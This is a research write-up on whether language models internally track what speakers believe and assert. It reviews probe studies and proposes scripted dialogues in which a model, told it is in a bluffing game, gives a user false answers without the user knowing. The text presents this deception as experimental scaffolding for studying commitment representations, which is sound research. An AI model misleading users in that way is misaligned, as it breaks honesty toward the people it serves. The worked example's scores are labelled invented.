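Tran's models kept many of their wrong answers because their beliefs were stable. When Tran asked Qwen2.5-7B the original questions in a fresh chat, it corrected none of the 81 errors. The errors therefore came from what the model had learned, or failed to learn, and not from a tendency to stay consistent with its earlier reply.

But stable belief doesn't explain why the probe's score rose. Asking again gives the model no new evidence, so it shouldn't strengthen a belief the model already had. The model also gave up its wrong answers easily when it was allowed to abstain. It abstained on 94% of the wrong answers it had kept, compared with 62% of the right ones.

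Commitment explains the rise better, because a model that repeats an answer commits to it a second time. But the model had also committed to all its first answers, and the probe could still separate the right ones from the wrong ones, so it can't be detecting only whether the model has made a claim. It might detect something like confidence that increases when the model repeats the claim.

The user's agreement with a wrong answer seems to have raised the score no more than asking again did. On questions left out of training, the score in Qwen2.5-7B rose by 0.32 in both cases. In Llama 3 8B, it rose less when the user agreed (0.12) than when the user only asked again (0.20). If the score followed the common ground, it should have risen more when the user agreed.

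The rise occurs even without exact repetition. In Qwen2.5-7B, scores rose by 0.40 when the model repeated a wrong answer word for word, and by 0.32 in the 14 cases where the wording changed but the answer was still wrong. The rise was only weakly related to how much more likely the answer's text had become. This counts against the simplest version of the expected-answer reading, although a probe could still detect some kind of fit with the conversation that the likelihood of the words doesn't capture.

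The answers that the model adopted from the user are harder to explain as persistence. The score rose by 0.64 when the adopted answer was right and fell by 0.35 when it was wrong. Both changes end at roughly 0.65 if the first answers started where they did on the probe's training questions, near 0 when wrong and near 1 when right. This rough estimate suggests that the probe may score a newly adopted answer similarly whether it is right or wrong, even though the direction of the changes looks like sensitivity to truth.

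The score also did not predict which errors a model would keep after a correction. Its AUROC was 0.39 for Llama 3 8B, 0.49 for Mistral 7B and 0.62 for Qwen2.5-32B, and none of these results was clearly different from chance. If the score measured how firmly a model believed an answer or was committed to it, the model should have kept higher-scoring errors more often.

Tran rescored the answers without the earlier dialogue to test whether that dialogue had caused the rise. The check failed because rescoring the first answers didn't reproduce their original activations closely enough, so the cause of the rise remains unknown.

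## Do models keep separate records of what each speaker says and believes?

Language models can represent what a character believes separately from what a story presents as fact. Researchers have decoded both from models' activations and changed the models' answers by editing those activations. But none of the experiments below shows that a model keeps a record of what each speaker has asserted. In most of them the character says nothing, and in the rest the researchers either had no way to separate what the character asserted from what the character believed or didn't look inside the model.

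### The probe that learned Alice's opinion

An early warning came from contrast-consistent search, the method that trains a truth probe without labels. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, applied it to film reviews, where the probe was supposed to learn whether a review was positive or negative. Each prompt had five parts:

1. An introduction describing Alice as an expert on reviews whose answers everyone copies.
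2. The review.
3. "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random.
4. The question "What do you think?"
5. The answer "I think it is positive" in one version and "I think it is negative" in the other.

Alice's opinion was random, so it gave no information about the review. Yet in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, the probe predicted her opinion accurately but failed to predict the review's sentiment. Without Alice in the prompt, the same method predicted the sentiment well.

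The method's loss allows this, because a probe that follows Alice's opinion can have zero loss, just like one that follows the review. Farquhar and colleagues proved that the same is true of any yes/no feature of the questions, so what the probe learns depends on which feature stands out most in the activations. When they ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed" at random, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of the probes separated the two words perfectly. Probes trained on labelled answers still worked well, so the activations still contained the information about the reviews.

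Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may have detected only whether the last word of the prompt matched the word in Alice's opinion, rather than tracking her belief.

Another of their experiments avoids this problem. Alice sorts texts by topic in a few worked examples and always gets texts about companies wrong, because she dislikes capitalism. On texts about companies that Alice hadn't yet classified, almost half of the probes favored the wrong answer. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting values.

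The probes had no stated opinion to match this time, but the result still doesn't show that they read a belief. The prompt implies that Alice gives wrong answers on purpose, so the probes predicted what she would say rather than what she thought. They may also have followed the expected answer, since the examples set a pattern of wrong answers about companies.

### Decoding what a character hasn't seen

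With labels, researchers can look for a character's belief directly. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) uses short stories in which the facts change and the main character may or may not notice. In one, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces the oat milk with almond milk. The story ends with a statement about the pitcher that can be true in the story, true according to Noor, both or neither.

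| | "The pitcher contains almond milk" | "The pitcher contains oat milk" |
|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | true in the story, true for Noor | false in the story, false for Noor |
| Noor doesn't see the swap | true in the story, false for Noor | false in the story, true for Noor |

Zhu and colleagues trained two probes on each attention head of Mistral-7B-Instruct, one to predict whether a statement was true in a story and the other to predict whether a character believed it. Probes on many heads, in all but the earliest layers, distinguished true statements from false ones. On most heads, the probes for the character's belief did no better than chance, but on a small group of heads in the middle layers they exceeded 80% accuracy.

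Suppose a head represented whether the statement was true in the story and whether Noor saw the swap, but only as two separate features. A linear probe could then classify at most three of the four cases in the table correctly, or 75%. The best heads reach 80%, so they probably represent something about how the two facts combine, which determines Noor's belief.

Zhu and colleagues interpret the probe for the story's facts as reading the model's own belief. The evidence doesn't establish this, because the model's only information about this pitcher comes from the narrator, so the probe could equally be reading the narrator's account.

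*Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to 12 Pythia and Llama-2 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Probes for the story's facts reached 95% accuracy in the smallest model and close to 100% in the larger ones. Probes for the character's belief reached about 80% in Llama-2 13B but only about 60% in Pythia 12B. Fine-tuning for chat helped the smaller models most, raising accuracy by up to 29 percentage points in Llama-2 7B.

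Two controls tested whether the probes were fitting noise. Probes trained on randomly shuffled labels performed at chance. Probes restricted to the main directions along which the activations vary kept most of their accuracy with far fewer weights to fit. These controls make overfitting unlikely, but the probes could still have used another feature of the stories that correlates with the character's belief.

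The readout of the character's belief also changed with the prompt, even when the right answer stayed the same. Accuracy generally fell when Bortoletto and colleagues added ten random tokens, a note that the statement referred to the end of the story, or a statement from an unrelated story. It rose only when they added a sentence stating the character's initial belief. That may be because the sentence reveals the answer in half the stories, where the character misses the change and so still holds the initial belief. Accuracy on the story's facts stayed at about 95% or higher under all these prompt changes.

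### Does editing the decoded belief change the answers?

Both groups also steered the models while the models were answering questions about the characters. Each scenario has one version in which the character sees the change and one in which they don't. A model that always assumed the character had missed the change would get the second version of every scenario right, so the useful measure is how often a model gets both versions of a scenario right.

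| Model and steering | Character sees the change | Character misses it | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, none | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral 7B, random direction | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Mistral 7B, belief direction | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek 7B, none | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek 7B, random direction | 72% | 49% | 40% |
| DeepSeek 7B, belief direction | 63% | 74% | 38% |
| Llama-2 13B chat, none | 84% | 56% | 47% |
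| Llama-2 13B chat, belief vector | 97% | 94% | 91% |

The direction that Zhu and colleagues used in Mistral and DeepSeek pushes the models towards "true for the character but false in the story". It substantially improved Mistral's answers. It mostly made DeepSeek more likely to answer that the character was mistaken, and the share of scenarios where both answers were right hardly changed.

Bortoletto and colleagues achieved a larger improvement in Llama-2, and the same vector helped with a different task, working out a character's belief from their actions (from 31% to 87% with both right). They see the vector as a direction for taking another person's perspective. But they computed it from the difference between correct and incorrect completions, so it may partly push the model towards correct answers in general.

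### Tracking a user's view through a conversation

The blog post *(How) do LLMs track user beliefs?* (2025) tests whether a model tracks the beliefs of users, who speak in the dialogue, unlike Noor. The test used 121 claims, many of them popular misconceptions, such as the idea that the Great Wall of China is visible from space. A second language model played users who believed the claim, disbelieved it or were unsure. After three to six turns about something else, the user returned to the topic with a neutral question, and linear probes read Qwen3-8B's activations at the last token of that message.

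On claims left out of training, a probe for the user's view was 81.7% accurate, compared with 57.9% for a classifier that used only word frequencies. A separate probe for whether the claim was true was 78.3% accurate, compared with 54.5% for the word-frequency classifier. The same token therefore carried information about both whether the claim was true and the user's view of it.

Information about the user's view seems to have reached the final token directly from the user's first message. Blocking attention from the final token to that message reduced accuracy on the user's view to 38–40%, close to the 33% expected from guessing among three options. Accuracy on the claim's truth stayed above 80%. The tokens in between could still attend to the first message, so they apparently hadn't carried the user's view forward in a form the probe could use.

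It isn't clear that the model used this information. Steering along the difference between believing and disbelieving users had no reliable effect, and the directions for different claims were only weakly similar, with cosine similarities of 0.1 to 0.2. The probe's label is also ambiguous, because a user who argues for a claim both conveys a belief in it and commits to it, and the test doesn't separate belief from commitment.

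An assertion may also change the truth readout. *Language Models Encode the Contextual Truth of Propositions* (Tran, Sarkar, Ramu and Rudinger, 2026) shows that when two language models work together in dialogue, a partner's assertion can shift a model's linear representation of a proposition's truth.

### One mechanism for belief, fiction and past time?

If a model looks up people's views as it needs them, it must have some way to select whose view to retrieve. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, tried to locate that step. They gave models texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red" and asked for either the colour Anna believes the cup to be or its real colour. They then searched for a small part of the activation that would change the answer when they copied it in from another text.

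In three models with about 7 billion parameters, they found two such parts:

- **A value slot**, which represents the colour. Copying it from another text changed answers about reality about as much as answers about Anna's belief, with 89% to 95% of the effect carrying over. It therefore doesn't seem to mark whose colour it is.
- **A router**, located at the question, which selects between Anna's belief and reality. Suppose the other text says that a bowl is really brown and asks for its real colour. Copying the router from there into a question about Anna's belief changes the answer from "blue" to "red", the real colour of the cup, and not to "brown".

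The slot works in much the same way whether the text states what Anna believes or the model has to infer it from what she saw. In the base models, a slot found with one kind of text had 74% to 97% of its usual effect on the other kind.

In a companion paper, *One Mechanism for Many Mental Spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) test whether the router is specific to belief by comparing beliefs with counterfactuals, fiction and past time in three models of about 3 billion parameters. A router found with one kind of context also worked on the others, scoring 0.71 to 0.89 on a scale where 1 means its effect was as large as on the kind it was found with. The lowest score is just above the 0.7 threshold the researchers had set for calling the mechanism shared. They label the two papers an internal working draft on the project page, so the details may change.

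In one experiment, a rule assigned objects to people by colour. Editing one part of the model's activation changed the colour it reported, while editing another part, nearly at right angles to the first, changed its conclusion about who should get the object. A readout that tracks what a model reports may therefore miss the information the model uses to reason.

If these results hold up, whose view a probe picks up depends on the token where it reads. At the word "blue", a probe might detect the colour but not whether it belongs to Anna's view or to the real cup. That distinction would appear only once a question called for it. Steele and colleagues also conclude that the model rereads values from the text when asked rather than keeping them in a dedicated store, which agrees with the attention-blocking result. A model could then behave as if it kept a list for each speaker while reconstructing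 the list from the transcript each time.

Steele and colleagues don't claim to have found a belief in the philosophical sense, and their texts don't isolate commitments. They call a belief "asserted" when the narrator states it, not when Anna does. The companion paper includes reported speech among its nine contexts, but its standard texts contrast the facts with a single alternative, and nobody in them believes one thing and says another.

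### Vouching for a sentence and reading it aloud

A model might understand what an assertion commits a speaker to without storing a list of those commitments. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested this with Moore's paradox, the oddness of saying "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." They wrote 200 such sentences, attributed them to a character called Robin, and asked 12 models, including Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and Claude Haiku 5.5, whether what she said made sense.

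Except for Haiku when it reasoned in writing, the models ranked the sentences as people do. They accepted Robin's sentences less often than harmless ones ending "but that's okay", and more often than contradictions ending "but it isn't". Paraphrases gave similar results, so the models weren't just recognising a familiar string of words.

The most useful test for commitment uses the same words in a different situation. A teacher asks Robin to read a line from her worksheet, "The side gate is closed", and add a comment. Robin says, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." This is sensible because reading a line aloud doesn't commit her to it. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often models accepted a sentence in the classroom than as a sincere statement.

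| Sentence | With written reasoning | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Robin reads the first half aloud, then denies believing it | +53 | +40 |
| Harmless sentence ending "but that's okay" | +6 | +15 |
| "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", where Robin reads nothing | −4 | +10 |

The classroom setting alone explains little of the change, because the last sentence gained much less. Most of the models responded to whether Robin was claiming the words were true or only reading them.

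Zheng and colleagues then tested whether the models reach these judgements by working out what a speaker would say. They had each model play both speaker and listener. As the speaker, it rated how likely Robin was to say each of four sentences in a given situation. As the listener, it was given one of the sentences and rated how likely each of 12 situations was. A listener who reasons about the speaker should consider only situations in which the speaker would say that sentence.

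Models often gave conflicting answers as speakers and as listeners. Suppose Robin has seen good evidence that a glass walkway is safe but still doesn't believe it. As speakers, most models ruled out "It is safe, but I don't believe that it is" and had Robin say that it wasn't safe. As listeners, they accepted that she might have said the sentence they had ruled out. In some situations, a model would never say this odd sentence as a speaker. As a listener, it still considered 2% to 34% of those situations possible without written reasoning, depending on the model family, and 27% to 58% with it.

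The models' written reasoning often cited a rule about the paradox, and Qwen and Haiku named Moore in more than 89% of cases. Zheng and colleagues conclude that models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than as a requirement on speakers. They caution, however, that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer.

The mismatch could also be smaller than it looks. Suppose Robin would say the odd sentence 2% of the time in the walkway case and 0.1% of the time in each of the other 11 situations. Robin would rarely say it even in the walkway case, but a listener who heard it and had no other information should give that case a probability of 0.02/0.031, or 65%. Zheng and colleagues converted the ratings to "possible" or "impossible" before comparing them, so they might sometimes have counted a consistent model as inconsistent.

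### From a character's belief to a speaker's commitments

None of these studies separates a speaker's beliefs from the same speaker's commitments inside a model. The table shows why.

| Study | Source of the person's view | What the person has vouched for | Activations studied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farquhar and colleagues, film reviews | the narrator reports it | nothing | yes |
| Zhu and colleagues; Bortoletto and colleagues | what the character saw | nothing | yes |
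| *(How) do LLMs track user beliefs?* | the user's own messages | much the same view | yes |
| Steele and colleagues, on belief | the narrator reports it, or what the character saw | nothing | yes |
| Zheng and colleagues | the character's words and situation | the claim if she asserts it, nothing if she reads it aloud | no |

To distinguish a record of what a character believes from a record of what she claims, a test needs a case where she claims something she doesn't believe. If Noor sees the swap and still tells a customer that the pitcher contains oat milk, she is committed to a statement she believes is false. A readout of her beliefs should score that statement low, and a readout of her commitments should score it high.

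A store of commitments would also have to record who made each claim, which the propositional probes of Feng and colleagues don't do. And it would have to change when someone takes a claim back. Suppose Noor tells the customer that the pitcher contains oat milk, and then notices the swap. Her belief changes immediately, but she remains committed to her claim until she corrects it. In the Noor stories, her belief changes, but she hasn't made an earlier claim that she would need to correct.

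## Which dialogues would make the readings predict different scores?

If Noor tells a customer something she doesn't believe, she is still committed to it. A similar experiment with a language model and its user could distinguish between the readings of a truth probe. The proposed experiment puts the same false claim into six short dialogues, which differ in who has vouched for the claim and who has accepted it, and compares the probe's scores.

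### Six dialogues about one false claim

The claims should be false, and the model should reject each one when there is no earlier conversation. Researchers can check this in much the same way as von Klinski and colleagues did, by sampling five answers to each question and keeping the question only if all five are right. "Sydney is the capital of Australia" would probably qualify. The experiment needs a few hundred such claims from several subjects, so that the result doesn't depend on any single claim.

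The dialogues must also give the model a reason to assert claims it rejects. A system prompt tells the model that it is playing a bluffing game, that it may give false answers whenever it likes, and that the user doesn't know about the game. The user takes the answers at face value, so a bluff commits the model just as a sincere assertion would. This differs from the wrong-answers quiz, where the user asked for false answers and had no reason to hold the model to them. The same prompt opens all six dialogues, and the researchers write every turn in advance.

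| Dialogue | What happens |
|---|---|
| Bluff accepted | The model says, "Sydney is the capital of Australia," and the user replies, "I accept that." |
| Bluff disputed | The model says the same sentence, and the user replies, "I don't accept that." |
| User's claim rejected | The user says the sentence, and the model replies, "I don't accept that." |
| Supposition | The user says, "Suppose Sydney is the capital of Australia," and the model agrees to suppose it. |
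| Bluff retracted | The model says the sentence and adds, "I take that back," before the user replies. |
| Quotation | The user says, "My uncle wrote, 'Sydney is the capital of Australia,'" and the model replies, "I'm sure he did." |

After each dialogue, the researchers add a form from a third party, marked as separate from the conversation. One item on the form is the sentence "Sydney is the capital of Australia", and the probe reads the activation at its full stop. Neither speaker asserts the sentence in the form, so the form doesn't add to what either speaker is committed to.

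### What each reading predicts

In the table below, "high" means that a claim scores higher than it would after a conversation that never mentions it. Every column except the second-to-last refers to the score on the form.

| Dialogue | World truth | Model belief | Common ground | Model's commitments | User's commitments | Expected answer, in conversation | Expected answer, on the form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
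| Bluff accepted | low | low | high | high | high | high | low |
| Bluff disputed | low | low | low | high | low | high | low |
| User's claim rejected | low | low | low | low | high | low | low |
| Supposition | low | low | high | low | low | high | low |
| Bluff retracted | low | low | low | low | low | low | low |
| Quotation | low | low | low | low | low | low | low |

The world-truth reading predicts a low score in every dialogue because the claim is false. The model-belief reading does too, because the model firmly rejects the claim and what the user and the uncle say is only weak evidence for it.

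The other predictions depend on the dialogue:

- **Bluff accepted.** The model has vouched for the claim, the user has agreed, and the claim has entered the common ground, so all three readings of the record predict a high score. If the user asked again, a bluffing model would probably repeat its answer.
- **Bluff disputed.** Only the model has vouched for the claim. The user's objection keeps it out of the common ground. The expected answer in conversation is still "Sydney", but this is the least certain cell in the table, because Tran's models often gave up their answers when a user objected.
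- **User's claim rejected.** Only the user is committed to Sydney. The model has just denied the claim and would be expected to deny it again.
- **Supposition.** Neither speaker vouches for the claim, so neither has a commitment to it. Both accept it for now, which makes it common ground on Stalnaker's definition. On Geurts's account, common ground consists of shared commitments, so this cell would be low. Within the supposition, the expected answer is "Sydney".
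- **Bluff retracted.** The model no longer stands behind the claim, and the user never accepted it. After the retraction, the expected answer is "Canberra".
- **Quotation.** The user has vouched only for what the uncle wrote, and the model has accepted only that. Nothing in the exchange makes "Sydney" the expected answer.

The last column is low throughout because a well-trained assistant that fills in a separate form should mark the claim as false. So only the three readings of the record predict any high scores on the form. All three predict a high score for the accepted bluff. The model's-commitments reading also predicts one for the disputed bluff, the user's-commitments reading for the user's rejected claim, and the common-ground reading for the supposition.

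The disputed bluff and the user's rejected claim are especially useful to compare because they contain the same two sentences in the same order, with only the speakers swapped. A probe that just detects a claim followed by a denial should score them alike.

### Questions the model gets wrong

None of these dialogues can separate world truth from model belief, because the model is right about every claim. That would take claims the model is wrong about. The closest existing example is Lu (2026), *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*. Four language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters each gave eight answers per question to questions about mathematics and film actors. Lu picked one right and one wrong answer to each question, asked the model whether it believed each answer was correct, and kept the pairs where it was fairly sure of both judgements.

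| Answer | Model's judgement | World truth predicts | Model belief predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | endorses it | high | high |
| right | rejects it | high | low |
| wrong | endorses it | low | high |
| wrong | rejects it | low | low |

Lu read the activations at the end of the answer, before the model had to judge it. One direction was the average activation for right answers minus the average for wrong ones, so it was fitted using only correctness labels. Lu fitted it on one subject and tested it on the other. In all eight tests, the direction tended to rank wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that the model rejected, with AUROCs from 0.567 to 0.874. A probe that tracked world truth would have scored below 0.5 on these tests.

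A simple model explains how correctness labels can produce such a probe. Suppose each activation contains a correctness feature of size α and a judgement feature of size β, each positive or negative. If a probe learns from right answers that the model endorses and wrong answers that it rejects, it combines both features. Its average score for a wrong but endorsed answer, minus its average for a right but rejected one, is then:

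difference = 4β² − 4α²

This assumes both features lie along directions of length 1. If α = 1 and β = 2, the difference is 12, so the probe gives a higher score to the answer the model endorses. The scores would track correctness only if the correctness feature were larger.

Lu then separated the features. With μ for the average activation of each group, the two directions are:

judgement = ½[(μ(right, endorsed) − μ(right, rejected)) + (μ(wrong, endorsed) − μ(wrong, rejected))]

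correctness = ½[(μ(right, endorsed) − μ(wrong, endorsed)) + (μ(right, rejected) − μ(wrong, rejected))]

Each direction averages two comparisons that hold the other feature constant. When Lu tested them on the other subject's conflict cases, the judgement direction predicted the model's judgement better than chance in all eight tests (AUROC 0.572 to 0.928), while the correctness direction predicted correctness worse than chance in all eight (0.167 to 0.441). The gap remained after Lu removed the part of the scores that answer likelihood and length could explain.

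This favors model belief over world truth, but it doesn't settle what the judgement feature is. The model had produced every answer itself, so having asserted an answer can't explain the differences. Its willingness to stand behind the answer could, and Lu acknowledges that the measure doesn't distinguish endorsement or commitment from a judgement of correctness. The model also gave the right answer to each question only some of the time, so its beliefs about the answers may have been unsettled.

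The proposed experiment would use more stable errors, where the model gives the same wrong answer every time and in several wordings. It would also add implanted false facts, such as the 450°F baking temperature, so that researchers can compare the same claim before and after the model learns it. Researchers can test both kinds of claim in the six dialogues. A model that believes the correct temperature is 450°F would bluff by saying "350°F". In every dialogue, a probe for world truth should score that statement high, and a probe for model belief should score it low.

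### Ruling out other explanations

**Wording.** Each script covers two claims, such as "Sydney is the capital of Australia" and "Toronto is the capital of Canada". In one version, the user accepts the Sydney bluff and disputes the Toronto bluff, and in the other, the reverse. The versions differ only in that the cities and countries swap places, so length, tone and vocabulary can't explain a difference in the scores. The researchers pair the other dialogues in the same way. They also run every script with the true counterparts, "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Ottawa is the capital of Canada", so that a claim's truth is independent of how the speakers treat it.

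**Likelihood.** Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their truth probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief, and the same could happen here. The researchers should therefore measure the expected answer in every dialogue, not assume it. The form can ask whether the item is true or false and have the model reply with a letter. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) gives a suitable formula, where p(A) is the probability of the letter for "correct" and p(B) the probability of the letter for "incorrect":

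P(true) = p(A) / [p(A) + p(B)]

If the model gives A a probability of 0.06 and B 0.54, P(true) is 0.10. Models can give one letter a higher probability regardless of its meaning, so the researchers ask again with the letters swapped and average the results. *BayesBench* (2026) describes this procedure for a question that researchers add to a conversation only for scoring and then discard so it can't affect later turns.

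As a second check, researchers could train a probe for likelihood alone on Marks and Tegmark's likely and unlikely text, which *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) treats as a test of plausibility rather than truth. If this probe's scores followed the same pattern across the six dialogues as the truth probe's, that pattern would be poor evidence of a record.

**Place of the readout.** Besides using the form, the researchers can have the user ask "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?" within the conversation, then score "Yes" and "No" as the model's reply, as Lampinen and colleagues did. The expected answer should matter most here. But a reply of "Yes" also commits the model to the claim, whatever it said before, so a probe for the model's commitments might give the same score in every dialogue. Identical scores across dialogues would therefore be weak evidence against the commitment reading,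 which the form tests better.

Researchers should define each position by its function, such as "the full stop of the item", rather than by counting back from the end of the text, because chat templates differ. *The Truth Was Never Gone* notes that the third token from the end is a different kind of token in Llama than in Gemma.

The first test should use an ordinary probe, trained on plain statements and then left unchanged, because the aim is to find out what such probes read. Refitting the probe for each dialogue could create differences that have nothing to do with the model. *The Truth Was Never Gone* demonstrates this with 14 versions of a prompt for Llama 3.1 8B, in the secret-bit game with allies and rivals. Probes refitted on conversations with allies had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on conversations with rivals, while a single unchanged probe had AUROCs from 0.875 to 1.000. For one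 prompt, both probes were perfect on new conversations with allies, but with rivals the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the unchanged one 0.986.

An unchanged probe can also fail. In a version of the game where the model had to compare two numbers to work out the bit, a probe carried over from the original game fell to 0.282 in one model, while refitted probes reached 1.000. It makes sense to report results for both unchanged and refitted probes.

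The researchers would then train separate new probes on the crossed data for truth, the model's commitments, the user's commitments and common ground. In ordinary training data, these labels nearly always agree. Here truth has no correlation with the others, because true and false claims go through the same dialogues. Each of the other three labels, which describe the record, applies in two of the six dialogues. Any two of them apply together only after the accepted bluff, so their correlation is 0.25. A probe that had learned the wrong label would therefore make many mistakes. If the probes for the three record labels succeeded, this would show that the activations contain a record, even if ordinary truth probes don't read it.

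Every probe should be trained on the same number of examples, unlike those in *The Truth Was Never Gone*. Another problem with that experiment was that the prompt stated the answer. The dialogues about Sydney never mention Canberra, so information about the real capital has to come from what the model has learned.

Comparing layers could also help. By layer 4 of Gemma 2 9B, a probe could read a bit stated in the prompt, but a probe trained on a bit the model had to infer performed at chance through layer 16. If a probe could read the model's commitments as early as the claim's words, it might be detecting a phrase such as "I accept that" instead of a record the model built from that phrase.

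**Held-out claims and shuffled labels.** The true and false versions of a claim should all go in the training data or all go in the test data. Otherwise, a probe could score well on the test data by using what it learned about Sydney in training. The researchers should also retrain each probe with its labels shuffled. If the retrained probe still scores above chance, something other than the labels is raising its score.

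### Where the labels come from

The researchers wrote the dialogues, so they know who has vouched for what, but wanting to defend their theory could bias how they label them. Annotators who don't know the predictions should therefore read each script and list what each speaker has committed to and what both accept. Several existing annotation schemes indicate how reliable such labels are and where they might go wrong.

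In *Finding Common Ground* (Markowska, Taghizadeh and colleagues, 2023), annotators labelled telephone conversations between friends or relatives. For each event a speaker mentioned, they recorded whether each speaker certainly believed it, possibly believed it, certainly disbelieved it or expressed no belief. They then decided, separately for each speaker, whether the event was new to the common ground, was already in it, or had been rejected. They had to read ahead, because a reply often reveals what the listener already believed.

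*Distributed Partial Information Puzzles* uses rules to derive common ground from annotators' labels, which record the relations between blocks that each participant accepts, doubts or denies. A relation that at least two people accept is common ground for them. Someone who doubts the relation leaves that group, and a denial deletes the shared relation.

*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* tracks commitments instead. A language model classifies each sentence of a debate as one of six moves, and the system updates the speaker's commitment store accordingly.

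The system in *Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also records each speaker's commitments and what each claim depends on. When a speaker withdraws a claim, the system identifies everything that depended on it.

The results use several measures. Cohen's kappa is the agreement between two annotators after allowing for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

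If two people agree on 90% of the labels and would agree on 80% by chance, κ is 0.10/0.20 = 0.5. F1 combines the share of assigned labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the system found. The Dice score measures how much two sets overlap. It is twice the number of shared items divided by the sum of the two set sizes.

| Scheme | Agreement between annotators | Automatic labelling |
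|---|---|---|
| Markowska and colleagues | κ from 0.58 to 0.87 between pairs of annotators | 91.8% accuracy for common ground with human belief labels, 79.2% without |
| *Distributed Partial Information Puzzles* | κ = 0.809 for what each person accepts | Dice 0.062 per turn and 0.369 at the end, against the structure the group built |
| *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* | not reported for moves | F1 of 0.60 to 0.62 for six moves, on 60 sentences |
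| He and colleagues | not reported | F1 from 0.59 (Qwen2.5-7B) to 0.91 (Claude Sonnet 4) for eight operations, in a 13-turn scenario |

Human labellers agree reasonably well, but automatic labelling is less reliable. In Markowska and colleagues' test data, always choosing the most common label would have scored almost as well as the classifier that had no human belief labels. That classifier was especially poor at detecting rejections, which the proposed dialogues depend on.

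Their definition of common ground is also a problem because it requires belief. Under their rule, an event counts as rejected if either speaker is certain that it is false. In the supposition dialogue, both speakers may well be certain that Sydney isn't the capital, so the rule would exclude a claim that Stalnaker's definition includes. Annotators would need a separate label for acceptance. Jokes, sarcasm and hypothetical statements also accounted for 12 of the 92 mistakes that one of their belief classifiers made.

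The rules in *Distributed Partial Information Puzzles* would handle the accepted and disputed bluffs correctly, because they count how many people accept a claim. But the scheme also assumes that people believe what they say, which is false for any bluff. The paper's low Dice scores are hard to interpret because the structure is an imperfect measure of what people have agreed. A group can agree on a block before anyone places it, or place one without discussing it.

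The move labels in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* would be more reliable here than their overall F1 score indicates. Most of the errors came from confusing challenges with neutral questions, and F1 rose to between 0.76 and 0.78 without challenges. That confusion would do little harm here because neither move changes a commitment store. But the test measured only the move labels, not whether the final stores were right.

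A record of which commitments depend on which would become useful if the researchers added a dialogue in which the user accepts the bluff before the model retracts it. Removing only the model's commitment would leave the user committed to Sydney, which the user accepted only because the model said it. With the system that He and colleagues describe, annotators could mark the user's acceptance as dependent on the model's claim and withdraw both together. On a benchmark of changing premises, GPT-4o labelled the dependencies and caught 4,355 of 4,361 relevant withdrawals.

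Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2025), in *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind*, define a commitment as an explicit agreement to take a specific action, with some sign in the dialogue that the person has taken it on. None of the six dialogues contains a commitment by that definition, because nobody agrees to do anything. The paper's annotators settled their disagreements together, so the final agreement of 100% doesn't measure how reliable the labels were.

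Labels based on transcripts of natural conversation can also miss disagreements that the participants didn't voice. In *Illusion of Alignment*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) found an average of 2.89 such disagreements per meeting across 18 real meetings. In one of their illustrations, an engineer agrees to "learn Torch" and studies the modern PyTorch, while the technical lead meant an older program. The transcript shows what each of them agreed to, but not that they understood it differently. The best existing language model reached an F1 of only 49.5% at finding such cases in synthetic dialogues. Scripted dialogues about capital cities mostly avoid this problem, which is a good reason to begin with them.

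### A worked example with invented scores

**All the scores in this example are invented.** They are averages over many false claims, read on the form. A score of 0 is the average for false claims the conversation never mentions, and 1 is the average for true claims it never mentions. The last column gives the log odds of the answer "true" on the form, log P(true) − log P(false), for the mixed result.

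| Dialogue | Clear result | Mixed result | Log odds, mixed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluff accepted | 0.62 | 0.55 | −1.0 |
| Bluff disputed | 0.58 | 0.35 | −2.4 |
| User's claim rejected | 0.10 | 0.12 | −4.0 |
| Supposition | 0.12 | 0.38 | −2.2 |
| Bluff retracted | 0.08 | 0.14 | −4.0 |
| Quotation | 0.12 | 0.10 | −4.0 |

The retracted bluff and the quotation mention the claim but leave nobody committed to it, so their average serves as a baseline. Three contrasts then test the three readings of the record:

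- model's commitments = bluff disputed − baseline
- user's commitments = user's claim rejected − baseline
- common ground = supposition − baseline

In the clear result, the baseline is (0.08 + 0.12)/2 = 0.10. The contrasts are 0.58 − 0.10 = 0.48 for the model's commitments, 0.10 − 0.10 = 0 for the user's commitments, and 0.12 − 0.10 = 0.02 for common ground. If the three effects add up, the accepted bluff should score 0.10 + 0.48 + 0 + 0.02 = 0.60, close to the actual 0.62.

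These numbers count against the user's commitments and against common ground as Stalnaker defines it. They also rule out common ground in Geurts's sense, because the user never accepted the disputed bluff. Repetition explains at most the baseline of 0.10. If the model also marks the claim as false on the form with a probability of 98% after every dialogue, the expected answer on the form can't explain the contrast of 0.48 either. The only remaining reading of the record is the model's commitments.

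World truth and model belief can't be the whole explanation, since the claim stays false and the model keeps rejecting it. But the probe may still read one of them as well. If the true counterparts average 1.15 over the same six dialogues and the false claims average 0.27, the difference is 0.88, nearly twice the contrast for the model's commitments. The probe would then be reading both the model's commitments and either truth or belief.

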